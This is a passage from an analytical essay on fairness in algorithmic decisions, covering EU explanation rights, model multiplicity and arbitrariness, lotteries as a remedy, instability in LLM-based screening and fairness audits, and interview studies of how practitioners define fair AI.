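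The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The lender does this when it tells Maria that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. The ruling does not require a company to use an interpretable model or publish its error rates for each group, so Maria could get a good explanation and still not know whether the lender discriminates.

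Fairwashing would not meet the Court's standard, because the published rule in the example is not the procedure the lender applied. But an applicant would struggle to discover the mismatch alone. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant can see. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court stressed that national law cannot exclude access to such information as a general rule.

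The Court said that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. On that reasoning, an explanation is a means to those ends. But the Court was interpreting a law, so its ruling does not settle whether secrecy is unfair in itself.

Counterfactual explanations may also work less well for some groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research by Artelt and Hammer, who found that minority groups receive less robust explanations. For these groups, a small mistake in the recorded facts is more likely to invalidate the lender's advice, so a loan applicant could follow it and still be refused again.

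Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides such a right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

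National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the high-risk uses whose rules the EU postponed in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets the new dates.

| Transparency duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system or when one is analysing their emotions | Since 2 August 2026 |
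| Mark AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Give organisations that use high-risk systems information about how they work and perform | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring |

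Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duties already in force apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Under these duties, Maria might learn that she is talking to a chatbot, but not why the lender refused her.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU did not postpone the article itself, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

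BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants companies that refuse to explain a decision to give reasons for the refusal.

Even after 2027, the AI Act will not cover every lender. It will generally exempt high-risk systems already in use before its rules start, unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep an old scoring system for years without having to explain its decisions to applicants under the Act, but it would still have to explain fully automated refusals under the GDPR.

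## Reproducibility and arbitrary decisions

Reproducibility was the last of the three qualities that Pant and colleagues added to freedom from bias, and one of their interviewees defined fairness in terms of it. The word has several meanings, some of which do not concern how a system treats people.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

In one sense, a system is reproducible if the same input always gets the same decision. Without this property, a lender's system could reject Maria's loan application on Monday and approve an identical one on Tuesday. Her loan would then depend on chance rather than on anything about her, and two people with identical records could get different decisions.

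Reproducibility can also mean that retraining a system would give the same decisions. Developers train a model on some sample of past borrowers, and a slightly different sample would have produced a slightly different model. The lender's model might refuse Maria every time she applies, even though a model trained on another sample would have approved her.

If an auditor's fairness test of a lender finds equal error rates for two groups on one run and a large gap on the next, the test is not reproducible, and neither result is good evidence of how the lender treats the groups. People also call a result reproducible when outsiders can check it, which requires the lender to disclose enough for them to do so.

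Unstable decisions affect Maria directly, so they may be unfair in themselves. A test that is unstable, or that nobody else can check, only makes it harder to tell whether the lender is unfair.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Model multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models decide some cases differently. Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants can choose between two models that predict who would repay a loan. Each model is wrong about 100 applicants, and 60 of those errors are the same, so the models disagree about 80 applicants.

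| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only model 1 is wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only model 2 is wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both models are right | 430 | 430 | 860 |

When only one model is wrong about someone, the two models give that person opposite answers. This happens to 40 + 40 = 80 applicants. Whether they get a loan depends only on which model the lender chose, and accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either.

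Suppose the applicants belong to two groups of 500, and every number in the table splits evenly between them. Each model wrongly refuses 25 of the 250 reliable borrowers in each group and wrongly approves 25 of the 250 unreliable ones. Both models therefore pass tests for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. These tests compare one model's totals across groups, so they cannot detect the 80 people who would have received a different decision from the other model.

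The number of people affected depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants and have no errors in common, they disagree about 200 people. With ten such models, each wrong about a different 100 people, every applicant would get a wrong answer from one of them. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) showed that, unless models make no mistakes, controlling their accuracy and group fairness does not in general limit multiplicity (similarly accurate models giving the same person conflicting decisions). It also found that methods for making models fairer to groups can increase multiplicity.

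### Whether an arbitrary decision is unfair

According to the argument that arbitrariness is unfair, a lender should have a good reason to refuse someone because a refusal can do harm. The lender can tell the 80 applicants what its model predicted, but an equally good model predicted the opposite. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) relate a version of this argument based on US credit law, which requires lenders to justify refusals. A refusal is harder to justify when another model of the same accuracy would have approved the loan.

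The complaint is strongest for reliable borrowers. But if the lender switched to model 2 to help the 20 whom only model 1 wrongly refuses, it would wrongly refuse 20 others instead. And the 30 reliable borrowers whom both models refuse gain nothing from the models' agreement.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs no one, at least in hiring and lending. They don't think "arbitrary" can mean "without a rule", because an algorithm is a rule and normally gives the same result for the same input. The most plausible meaning, in their view, is that the rule serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a lender that wants to make money turns away good customers. A rejected applicant who objects would then be claiming that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently, which is an odd demand.

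They give a similar answer to people who say a lender must treat like cases alike. Two applicants are alike only relative to some purpose. If the purpose is to find people who will repay, a rule that treats two equally reliable borrowers differently just doesn't serve that purpose very well.

Creel and Hellman make exceptions for employers that promised to use certain criteria and for criminal justice, where people have a right to accurate decisions. Someone who thinks lenders also owe applicants reasonable care will want more exceptions. But even a careful lender may find two models that serve its aims equally well, and choosing either one would not be arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense.

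They think the moral problem begins when one system shuts the same person out everywhere. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a hiring model's training data happened to be terrible employees, so the model rejects everyone who went there. If one employer uses it, a good applicant from Williams can work elsewhere. If most employers use it, or use different models trained on the same data, that applicant may not find a job at all. Excluding someone from so many opportunities needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks and even an accurate rule may not provide.

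Such exclusion can happen even if the system passes every parity test. It is a risk, for example, when a company such as pymetrics reuses game results for several employers.

### Lotteries

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose at random among good models for each decision. They imagine ten well-qualified people among 1,000 applicants. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. If five employers use the first model, all five reject Juan. If each employer instead tosses a coin to choose between the models, the chance that all five reject Juan is 1 in 32, and the same is true for Alice. Each employer still misses only one good candidate.

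This remedy makes decisions less reproducible, since Juan could send the same application twice and get different answers. If the remedy is fair, fairness does not require that the same input always get the same decision. Many philosophers regard a lottery as a fair way to divide something scarce among people with equal claims. An employer could record each draw so that an auditor could rerun the process and confirm that nobody had interfered.

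A lottery is harder to defend when people are not competing for something scarce. A defendant who would not reoffend has a strong claim to release, and releasing them does not require the court to jail anyone else. Choosing between two models at random would not respect that claim.

### What people think of multiplicity

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults. Each considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whose taxes to audit or upgrading airline passengers. They rated a model's fairness on four seven-point questions. They then learned that a second model's decisions matched those of human experts just as often but differed from the first model's in some cases, and they answered the questions again.

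On average, this news did not significantly change the ratings. Ratings of the model's outcomes fell by 0.12 points per question, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. Both changes are tiny, but their pattern is the opposite of what one might have expected, since scholars who worry about multiplicity mostly think that it makes the procedure unfair.

Participants had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagreed. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected remedies, some of which carried a small extra cost. When letting a human expert decide was an option, they chose it 79.5% of the time, more often than any other remedy. They chose a random decision only 27.9% of the time. The only similarly unpopular remedy was automatically giving the person the bad outcome. They also tended to reject keeping the original model's answer, which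 is what developers normally do, but were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model to settle the disagreement.

This is evidence that a lottery doesn't make people feel fairly treated, but not that a lottery is unfair. Participants did often suggest random choice for seat upgrades, which are scarce and which nobody has much of a claim to. They also found multiplicity hard to think about, and nobody told them that their own result depended on the choice of model. Knowing this might have lowered their ratings, since Wang and colleagues found that people judge an algorithm less fair when its decision goes against them.

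Human review is practical if only 80 of 1,000 cases are in dispute. But Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplicity affects 44% of cases in the COMPAS data, even among simple linear models. A human decision may also depend on who happens to review the file.

However, an arbitrary score may not sway people who make decisions with the help of an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73.2% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, alongside the full application.

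When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly be as large as one percentage point, which would matter when so few applicants get in. The result also may not apply to lenders that refuse everyone above a certain score.

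### How much decisions change with retraining

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often models trained on different samples of the same data disagree. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models give the same answer. If B models include B₀ that clear the person and B₁ that flag them, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

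With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, about 0.7 if they split 82 to 19, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

On the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the predictions about them were effectively coin tosses. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups, and average differences in error rates were small, so a comparison between groups would not have revealed the problem. In another common data set, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. A broader bias test could detect that inequality, but removing it would not necessarily make anyone's prediction less arbitrary.

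Retraining does not always change predictions so much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models to predict reoffending by people leaving prison in Catalonia. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the differences concerned people close to the threshold. The results are not directly comparable with those from COMPAS, because these models were all trained on the same records rather than on different samples, and they had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation.

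Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, since an overestimate harms the prisoner. Compared with the single models they started from, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%.

The lender could similarly approve everyone whom either of its models would approve. It would then wrongly refuse 30 people instead of 50 and wrongly approve 70 instead of 50. It would still make 100 errors in total, but no applicant it refused could complain that the other model would have given them a loan.

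### Language models that change their answers

Once trained, the lender's model gives the same answer every time, but many language models do not, because they generate text partly at random. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, assess 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. They compared each run's shortlists of five candidates with shortlists based on the average scores. A typical run left out 18.3% of the candidates on the average-score shortlists with GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6% with GPT-6 Luna, although ties for last place explain some of these omissions.

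Small changes in wording can also affect decisions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used AI to rewrite complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles, meant to reflect differences in age, education, social class and place. Three AI systems, including the older GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided what remedy each complaint deserved.

Complaints written in the style of older, more educated or higher-class people did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the facts, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent AI checkers found no important change.

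Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gaps linked to education and social class by about 90%, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. A company could therefore almost eliminate a group disparity and still give a customer a different answer because of how they phrased their complaint. Priest recommends that auditors report the two problems separately.

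### Fairness tests that change their results

Random variation can also mislead an auditor. When Ul Haq and colleagues added names or statements of gender, ethnicity or origin to the CVs, they found no statistically significant effect on the two GPT models' average scores or ranks. But the models' answers varied so much between identical runs that a real bias could have gone unnoticed, and an auditor who ran the test only once could mistake noise for bias.

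Cooper and colleagues think that this mistake is common in fairness research. The gaps between groups varied widely among the individual models they trained. When they combined many models and made no prediction when the models disagreed too much about a person, the gaps were small in nearly every data set. On the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between white and other defendants was 2 or 3 percentage points.

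This does not refute ProPublica's finding of a 21-point gap between Black and white defendants, because ProPublica tested the scores that officials used, while Cooper and colleagues trained their own models. Their method can also leave many cases undecided, almost half in one test on the COMPAS data, and whoever decides those cases could bring the gap back.

Even the computer that runs a model can affect the result. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, repeated fairness tests on the same models and records but changed the hardware and numerical precision. With strict precision, a small language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three different processors. But when they ran a larger model, Mistral Small 3.2, in a common lower-precision format, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points,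 so the model went from failing to passing a test with a 5-point limit.

The lower-precision version was not necessarily fairer. Whenever a change of settings reversed a pass or fail, the result was so close to the limit that sampling error could also have reversed it. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare in advance which settings they will test and report the range of results along with the sampling uncertainty.

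### Consistent unfairness

A system can also be perfectly reproducible and unfair. Ul Haq and colleagues tested a model, Laya, that gave every CV the same score in all seven runs. But it ranked identical qualifications differently depending on the candidate's stated race. In pools of 41 to 65 candidates, adding a line that said the candidate was Black moved a CV up by an average of 0.7 places, while a line that said the candidate was Asian moved it down by an average of 1.6.

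Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Cooper and colleagues point out that every model from a training process could agree about someone and be wrong. A consistently applied rule can also be unreasonable, as when the welfare office punishes lateness just as harshly every time.

Consistency can make things worse for the person affected. If the lender's model always overstates the risk of people who have recently moved home, it will refuse Maria every time she applies, whereas a less consistent model might eventually approve her. But a consistent fault is easier to prove, because an auditor could submit her application with and without the move, get the same two results every time, and show the lender what to fix.

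## What guidelines and practitioners mean by fair AI

Pant and colleagues thought that most official guidelines equate fairness with eliminating bias, whereas the people who build AI seemed to expect more of a fair system. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because some guidelines go beyond freedom from bias and hardly any interviewee named more than one quality.

### What the guidelines include

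The Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies. Under the fairness principle, AI systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly against individuals, communities or groups. The full text also calls for consulting people a system may affect, giving everyone equitable access and treatment, and complying with anti-discrimination law.

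The same document covers accuracy, transparency and reproducibility, but under other principles. Under the reliability and safety principle, systems should be "reliable, accurate and reproducible as appropriate". The transparency principle covers the key factors behind a decision, and the contestability principle gives people a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them. A developer who followed all eight principles would therefore provide everything Pant and colleagues want, although only part of it would count as fairness.

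In October 2025 the Australian government published its Guidance for AI Adoption, a simpler set of six practices that builds on these principles. Its page on the principles now describes them in the past tense.

An independent group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's guidelines. The group published them in April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *European Commission*). The guidelines include fairness both as one of four ethical principles and as part of one of seven practical requirements.

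The requirement combines fairness with diversity and non-discrimination. PANELFIT's *Fairness, diversity and non-discrimination*, guidance from a European research project, quotes the expert group's explanation that this involves equal treatment, inclusive design that gives everyone equal access, and a role for the people a system affects. Developers must also avoid "unfair bias". PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* quotes a passage in which the experts extend this term to harm from exploiting consumers' own biases and from companies colluding on prices.

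Fairness requires more than freedom from bias. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the guidelines, reports that they give fairness "both a substantive and a procedural dimension". The substantive dimension includes non-discrimination, equal access to goods and services, and a ban on deceiving people. The procedural dimension is people's ability to contest decisions and "seek effective redress", which requires human oversight, accountability and explainable decisions.

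Suppose the lender in the earlier examples removed every group disparity but still refused Maria without giving a reason or letting her appeal. The lender would be fair if fairness meant only freedom from bias, but it would not meet the EU principle. A lender that published a misleading account of its model would also fail to meet that principle, because it would deceive people. The experts link explanations to people's ability to contest a decision, as the Court of Justice did when it interpreted the GDPR in 2025.

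Pant and colleagues quote the EU requirement but not the principle, so they leave out this procedural side. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the expert group produced a self-assessment checklist in July 2020 to help developers put the requirements into practice. Developers who work from it may never read the principle, so they may easily leave out the procedural side too.

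| | Australia | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Part of fairness | Part of fairness |
| Inclusion and access | Part of fairness | Part of fairness |
| Accuracy and reproducibility | Under reliability and safety | Under technical robustness and safety |
| Transparency | A separate principle | A separate requirement, but fair procedures also need explanations |
| Challenge and redress | A separate principle | Part of fairness |

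American guidance does not fit the contrast well either, because NIST warned in its 2023 framework that a system may be unfair even after its developers have mitigated harmful biases.

The statements from Microsoft, IBM and Google are shorter. Pant and colleagues quote Microsoft's principle as of 2024: "AI systems should treat all people fairly". IBM emphasised minimising bias and including a wide range of people. Google recommended setting clear goals for fairness, using representative data, checking for unfair biases and analysing how well a system performs. All three companies listed transparency separately from fairness.

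Microsoft's definition of fairness doesn't mention bias, although Pant and colleagues cite the company as defining fairness as the absence of bias. It defines fairness with the word "fairly", so it is compatible with almost any view of what fairness requires. Pant and colleagues also write that the companies' definitions leave out accuracy. That is true of the quoted definitions, although Google's advice to analyse performance comes close to including it.

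A hospital whose system misses 15% of cancers in every group should replace it whether a guideline puts accuracy under fairness or under reliability. But the classification can matter, because organisations do not always check every principle. If a bank pays an auditor to certify only that its system is fair, the auditor's definition of fairness determines whether anyone checks for careless mistakes or the lack of an appeal.

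### Which kind of fairness comes first

The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky also criticise official guidance for not establishing which kind of fairness should prevail when two kinds conflict. Australia's principle, for example, calls for equitable treatment and also mentions the concern that AI could have a disparate impact on vulnerable groups. The lender treats applicants with the same risk score alike, but it refuses reliable borrowers more often in group A than in group B. The principle does not settle whether the lender should keep its single threshold or equalise those refusal rates.

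The later *Implementing Australia’s AI Ethics Principles in government*, from the Australian Department of Finance, instructs agencies to "define fairness in context", which leaves them to decide what fairness means. Google's advice to set clear goals for fairness similarly leaves the choice of goals to the developer.

A ranking of the kinds of fairness set in advance is unlikely to suit every case, because a false positive that sends someone to jail is much worse than one that offers them free counselling. Guidance could still require an agency to state which measure it chose, which it gave up and why. Without such a rule, two agencies could adopt opposite policies for the same kind of decision and both claim to have followed the principle.

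### What 22 practitioners said

Pant and colleagues planned their interviews between July and October 2023 and advertised for participants on LinkedIn and Twitter. Only three suitable people came forward at first, and another 19 joined after the researchers offered a 50 Australian dollar gift card. Of the 22 participants, 13 lived in Australia, 17 were men and nine had at most two years' experience developing AI.

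All the participants had technical jobs, so the study does not show what managers, lawyers or compliance officers think. The researchers also accepted only people who had dealt with a fairness problem at work, so they may have thought about fairness more than most of their colleagues.

Each interview lasted 40 to 45 minutes. The researchers deliberately offered no definition of fairness and asked participants what they would consider fair.

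| Description of a fair system | Participants |
|---|---|
| Free of bias, or with very little | 10 |
| Accurate | 5 |
| Transparent or explainable | 4 |
| Reproducible | 1 |
| Uses a good amount of data | 1 |
| Has proper algorithms | 1 |

One person appears twice in this table. Another is missing because the paper counts them among those who named a desirable quality but does not report which quality.

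The person who appears twice wanted a fair system to be free of bias and to have algorithms that help developers "treat your groups fairly", which are very close to the same quality. So the paper reports no participant who defined a fair system as both unbiased and either accurate, transparent or reproducible. Ten different people named those three qualities, and each named only one of them.

Pant and colleagues reached their conclusion by pooling these answers. But if some practitioners mention the absence of bias and others mention accuracy, it does not follow that any of them thinks fairness requires both. Taken as strict definitions, the answers contradict one another. Someone who defines fairness as the absence of bias must think that an unbiased system is fair, while someone who defines it as accuracy should accept that a biased system could be fair if it is accurate enough.

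Taking the answers that strictly would be a mistake, though, because people who answer an open question in conversation usually mention what comes to mind first and may leave out what seems obvious. The order of the questions makes this more likely. Before asking about fairness, the interviewers had asked participants what bias was, whether they had come across it, what had caused it and how they had dealt with it. Some people may have kept talking about bias because it was on their minds. Others may have felt they had already covered it and looked for something new to add.

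### What they do about fairness

The participants' answers about their own work suggest that nearly all of them connect fairness with bias. The paper identifies who gave each answer, so we can compare each participant's answers to different questions. Twelve participants described fairness without mentioning bias, but 11 of them described some way of detecting or reducing bias when the interviewers asked how they ensure that a system is fair.

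Across the whole group, 17 people said they balance their training data, for instance by creating extra examples of cases that are rare in it. Eight said they check for inaccuracy. The paper reports no method for making a system transparent or reproducible, although five people had defined fairness in those terms.

This is some evidence that practitioners treat freedom from bias as necessary for fairness, however they define it. But they may work on bias because their tools and training make that easy. A developer can balance a data set alone in an afternoon, while an appeals process needs staff, money and a manager's approval.

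It is also unclear how much of this work concerns bias. Ten participants said they detect bias by running the system on test data. An engineer in Nepal explained that developers set aside part of their data for testing and that without this step "we won't know if the model we created has biases". But such a test normally measures accuracy. It reveals a disparity between groups only if the developer compares their results, and it cannot reveal a fault that the training and test data share. One data scientist in Australia described looking for segments of the data where the system performed worse, which is much closer to a bias test.

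Participants' views about the harm from unfair systems were similarly broad. Eleven mentioned financial losses for the company, and ten said users would get a flawed product. Only four mentioned discrimination or emotional distress. Many participants therefore seem to have thought of an unfair system mainly as one that doesn't work well. That would explain why accuracy was the most common answer after freedom from bias.

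Two participants doubted that anyone could remove all bias. One, a data scientist, reasoned that a model reflects its data and that real data are never perfect, so developers can only reduce bias "to a certain acceptable level". The other, a machine learning engineer, thought that no model was free of bias and defined a fair one as having very little. Both treated fairness as a matter of degree, so a system with some bias could still be fair. But somebody then has to decide how much bias is acceptable, and neither proposed a way to do that.

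Pant and colleagues also use Harrison and colleagues' survey about bail in two conflicting ways. They first report that it does not match their own findings, because its participants did not always see unbiased models as fair, while some practitioners equated fairness with the absence of bias. Later they cite the same result to support their claim that freedom from bias is not enough. Each comparison fits some of the interviewees, but if the survey conflicts with the answers of the ten who defined fairness as the absence of bias, it does not easily support a conclusion about the whole group.

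### What the same people call bias

The ten participants' idea of a fair system depends on what they meant by bias. *What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports the first part of the same interviews. Eighteen of the 22 people described bias as the use of unsuitable data, 12 as a system's preference for one thing over another, and two as the use of an unsuitable algorithm. Several gave more than one description.

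One engineer gave the example of a data set from only a few geographic areas, which would not produce a model that works elsewhere. Such data is unrepresentative, but it may or may not lead to unfair treatment. The idea of bias as a preference is not much more specific, because every lending system favors some applicants over others, and its fairness depends on whether there is a good reason for doing so.

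Comparing the two papers shows that five of the ten people who equated fairness with freedom from bias had described bias only as a problem with data. For them, a fair system may simply be one built with suitable data. Freedom from bias in that sense is not sufficient for fairness, since the welfare office that punishes lateness so harshly is unfair even though its data is perfect.

The companion paper concludes that practitioners understand bias more comprehensively than companies do, because definitions such as IBM's often leave out the causes of bias. But the IBM definition it quotes refers to "human biases that skew the original training data or AI algorithm". This covers both causes that practitioners mentioned and adds a third, the prejudices of the people involved.

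### Other studies of practitioners

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in their invitations, to avoid attracting only people already interested in it. Their participants are therefore a useful comparison with Pant and colleagues' participants, who had all dealt with fairness problems.

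Twelve of the 26 practitioners described fairness in terms of good data and the results it produces. Ten described it in terms of the model's behaviour, such as whether characteristics like gender affect its decisions. Four described it as an ethical responsibility. One of those four, a software developer, had no way to measure fairness but thought it included reporting everything ethically, which is close to treating transparency as part of fairness.

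Boufaied and colleagues found that many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. One researcher, discussing a Covid-19 data set, thought a model was fair "if accuracy is greater than 80%". But if 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority group, a model that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else is 90% accurate, so it would count as fair by this rule.

After that answer, the interviewer explained that fairness meant not discriminating against people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and gave an example. The researcher's later answers were more relevant. Another participant, who said he had never heard of fairness in AI, eventually described a fair model as one that does not let sensitive characteristics influence its decisions. Boufaied and colleagues present this as growing understanding, which is probably partly right, but participants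 who had just heard the interviewer's definition also had an obvious reason to repeat it.

The emphasis on data dates back to at least 2018. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and a survey of another 267 practitioners. Boufaied and colleagues summarise its main finding as a mismatch between researchers, who concentrated on correcting algorithms, and practitioners, who gave priority to collecting better data.

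Some practitioners know that accuracy and fairness differ. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites research in which practitioners struggled to convey that accuracy is not always a suitable measure of fairness, especially when some groups have much less data than others.

Even experts may settle for less than they believe fairness requires. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in machine learning fairness from universities and industry. The researchers found that the specialists looked for a satisfactory evaluation of fairness instead of an ideal one because they had to balance competing interests, often lacked power or access, and needed to win support from others. A team that tests only for bias may therefore have a much broader idea of fairness but no permission to act on it.

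The practitioners interviewed by Pant and colleagues faced similar pressure. Several said they had to get a working product out first and consider bias afterwards. One said the client might hire someone else if the team missed its deadline.

*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation (Malone-Gawu, 2025), contains the strongest statements that technical work is not enough. It reports interviews with nine practitioners, although its participant table lists ten and another passage mentions eleven. They included data scientists, consultants, company founders and a specialist in inclusive AI, and some joined because colleagues recommended them. They are probably more interested in ethics than a typical engineer.

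These participants emphasised that technical corrections alone cannot make AI fair, and that fairness also requires accountability and more diverse teams. Many of them thought that technical corrections fail to remove bias. One said that models which supposedly fix bias are still biased, "just biased differently". Someone who believes this could still think that a truly unbiased system would be fair, so the participants' view is mostly different from the claim that freedom from bias is not sufficient for fairness.

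One project manager came closer to separating fairness from other qualities, saying that most users assume a system is fair "because they confuse precision with justice". The manager meant "precision" in its everyday sense, and thought users made the same mistake that Boufaied and colleagues found among practitioners.

### Do practitioners see more, or are they confused?

Some practitioners define fairness as accuracy, transparency or reproducibility, though most guidelines list these separately. They may have learned from experience that an unbiased system can still treat people unfairly, or they may use "fair" loosely for any system that works well.

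Which of these explanations is right matters because Pant and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider practitioners' understanding when writing guidelines on fairness. This would improve the guidelines if practitioners have noticed something that the guidelines omit. But if practitioners are confused, it could spread their confusion, and a company might then present an ordinary accuracy test as proof that its system is fair.

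The two research teams interpreted very similar answers in opposite ways. One of Pant's participants said that a fair model "should be 100% accurate", and Pant and colleagues treated accuracy as a desirable attribute that guidelines overlook. One of Boufaied's participants set the threshold at 80% accuracy, and Boufaied and colleagues treated the answer as a misunderstanding. They had defined fairness in advance as the absence of discrimination, so they were bound to see accuracy as a mistake, whereas Pant and colleagues had no definition to judge answers against.

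Demanding 100% accuracy as a condition for fairness is more defensible than demanding 80%, because a system that never makes mistakes cannot make more of them about one group than another. If a system does make mistakes, its accuracy does not indicate who suffers from them.

There is a serious case that practitioners see more. Philosophers who think that unfairness does not require a comparison with anyone else could agree that a careless system treats people unfairly. Harrison's participants also complained about high error rates that were equal for both races. The EU's experts made explanations part of fair procedure, which supports the four practitioners who mentioned transparency. One of them thought that a fair model should explain why it produced a particular outcome, and Maria would need that explanation to contest her refusal.

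But much of the evidence about accuracy suggests that practitioners are confused. Ten of Pant's participants said they found bias or fairness hard to understand. One engineer described a fair model as one that performs about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. That is a standard test of whether a model works, but a model could pass it while making nearly all its mistakes about one group. Participants also spoke far more about flawed products and lost money than about people a system had wronged.

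The single answer about reproducibility is harder to classify. The research scientist who gave it wanted something that people could test, check and improve. The scientist may have meant that unstable decisions are unfair, but seems more likely to have wanted systems that others can inspect. In that case, reproducibility helps people find unfairness, and the answer doesn't support the idea that an irreproducible decision is unfair in itself.

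So confusion better explains most of the accuracy answers, while the transparency answers may well reflect a broader view of fairness. This judgement is tentative because it relies on one or two sentences from each person. Many practitioners probably have no settled view of fairness. A data scientist who works mainly with sensor data, as one of Pant's participants did, may never have needed one.

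### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could learn more by asking practitioners to judge examples that separate fairness from quality. One example should involve no people, such as factory software that checks for faulty bolts and makes many mistakes. Someone who calls this software unfair is using the word to mean that it works badly.

Other examples could vary one quality at a time, as in this table. Groups A and B are the same size.

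| Example | If "fair" just means "good" | If fairness includes more than freedom from bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt-sorting software makes many mistakes | Unfair | Neither fair nor unfair |
| One lending model is correct for 98% of group A and 84% of group B, and another for 88% of both | The first is fairer, because it is 91% accurate overall | Overall accuracy does not settle it |
| A lender makes equally many careless mistakes about both groups | Unfair, because the system is poor | Unfair, because applicants deserve reasonable care |

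In the last example, both kinds of practitioner would call the lender unfair, but only one would mention what it owes its applicants. An interviewer who recorded their judgments but not their reasons would miss this difference.

To test the claim directly, researchers should also ask each person whether a biased system could be fair and whether an unbiased one could be unfair. They would then have a consistent set of answers from each person instead of pooled answers from different people. Participants would first have to explain what they mean by bias, because someone who means unsuitable data and someone who means wrongful discrimination could give the same answer for different reasons.

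Another test is to show practitioners a guideline that defines fairness as non-discrimination and ask whether it leaves anything out. Someone with a considered view that fairness includes accuracy should object and give a reason, while someone who had confused the two would probably accept the definition. Boufaied's interviews came close to this test, but the interviewer presented the definition as the right answer, which made it awkward to disagree. A better test would show participants the Australian and EU texts side by side and ask which they prefer and why. The Australian text lists the right to challenge a decision separately from fairness, while the EU text makes it part of fairness.

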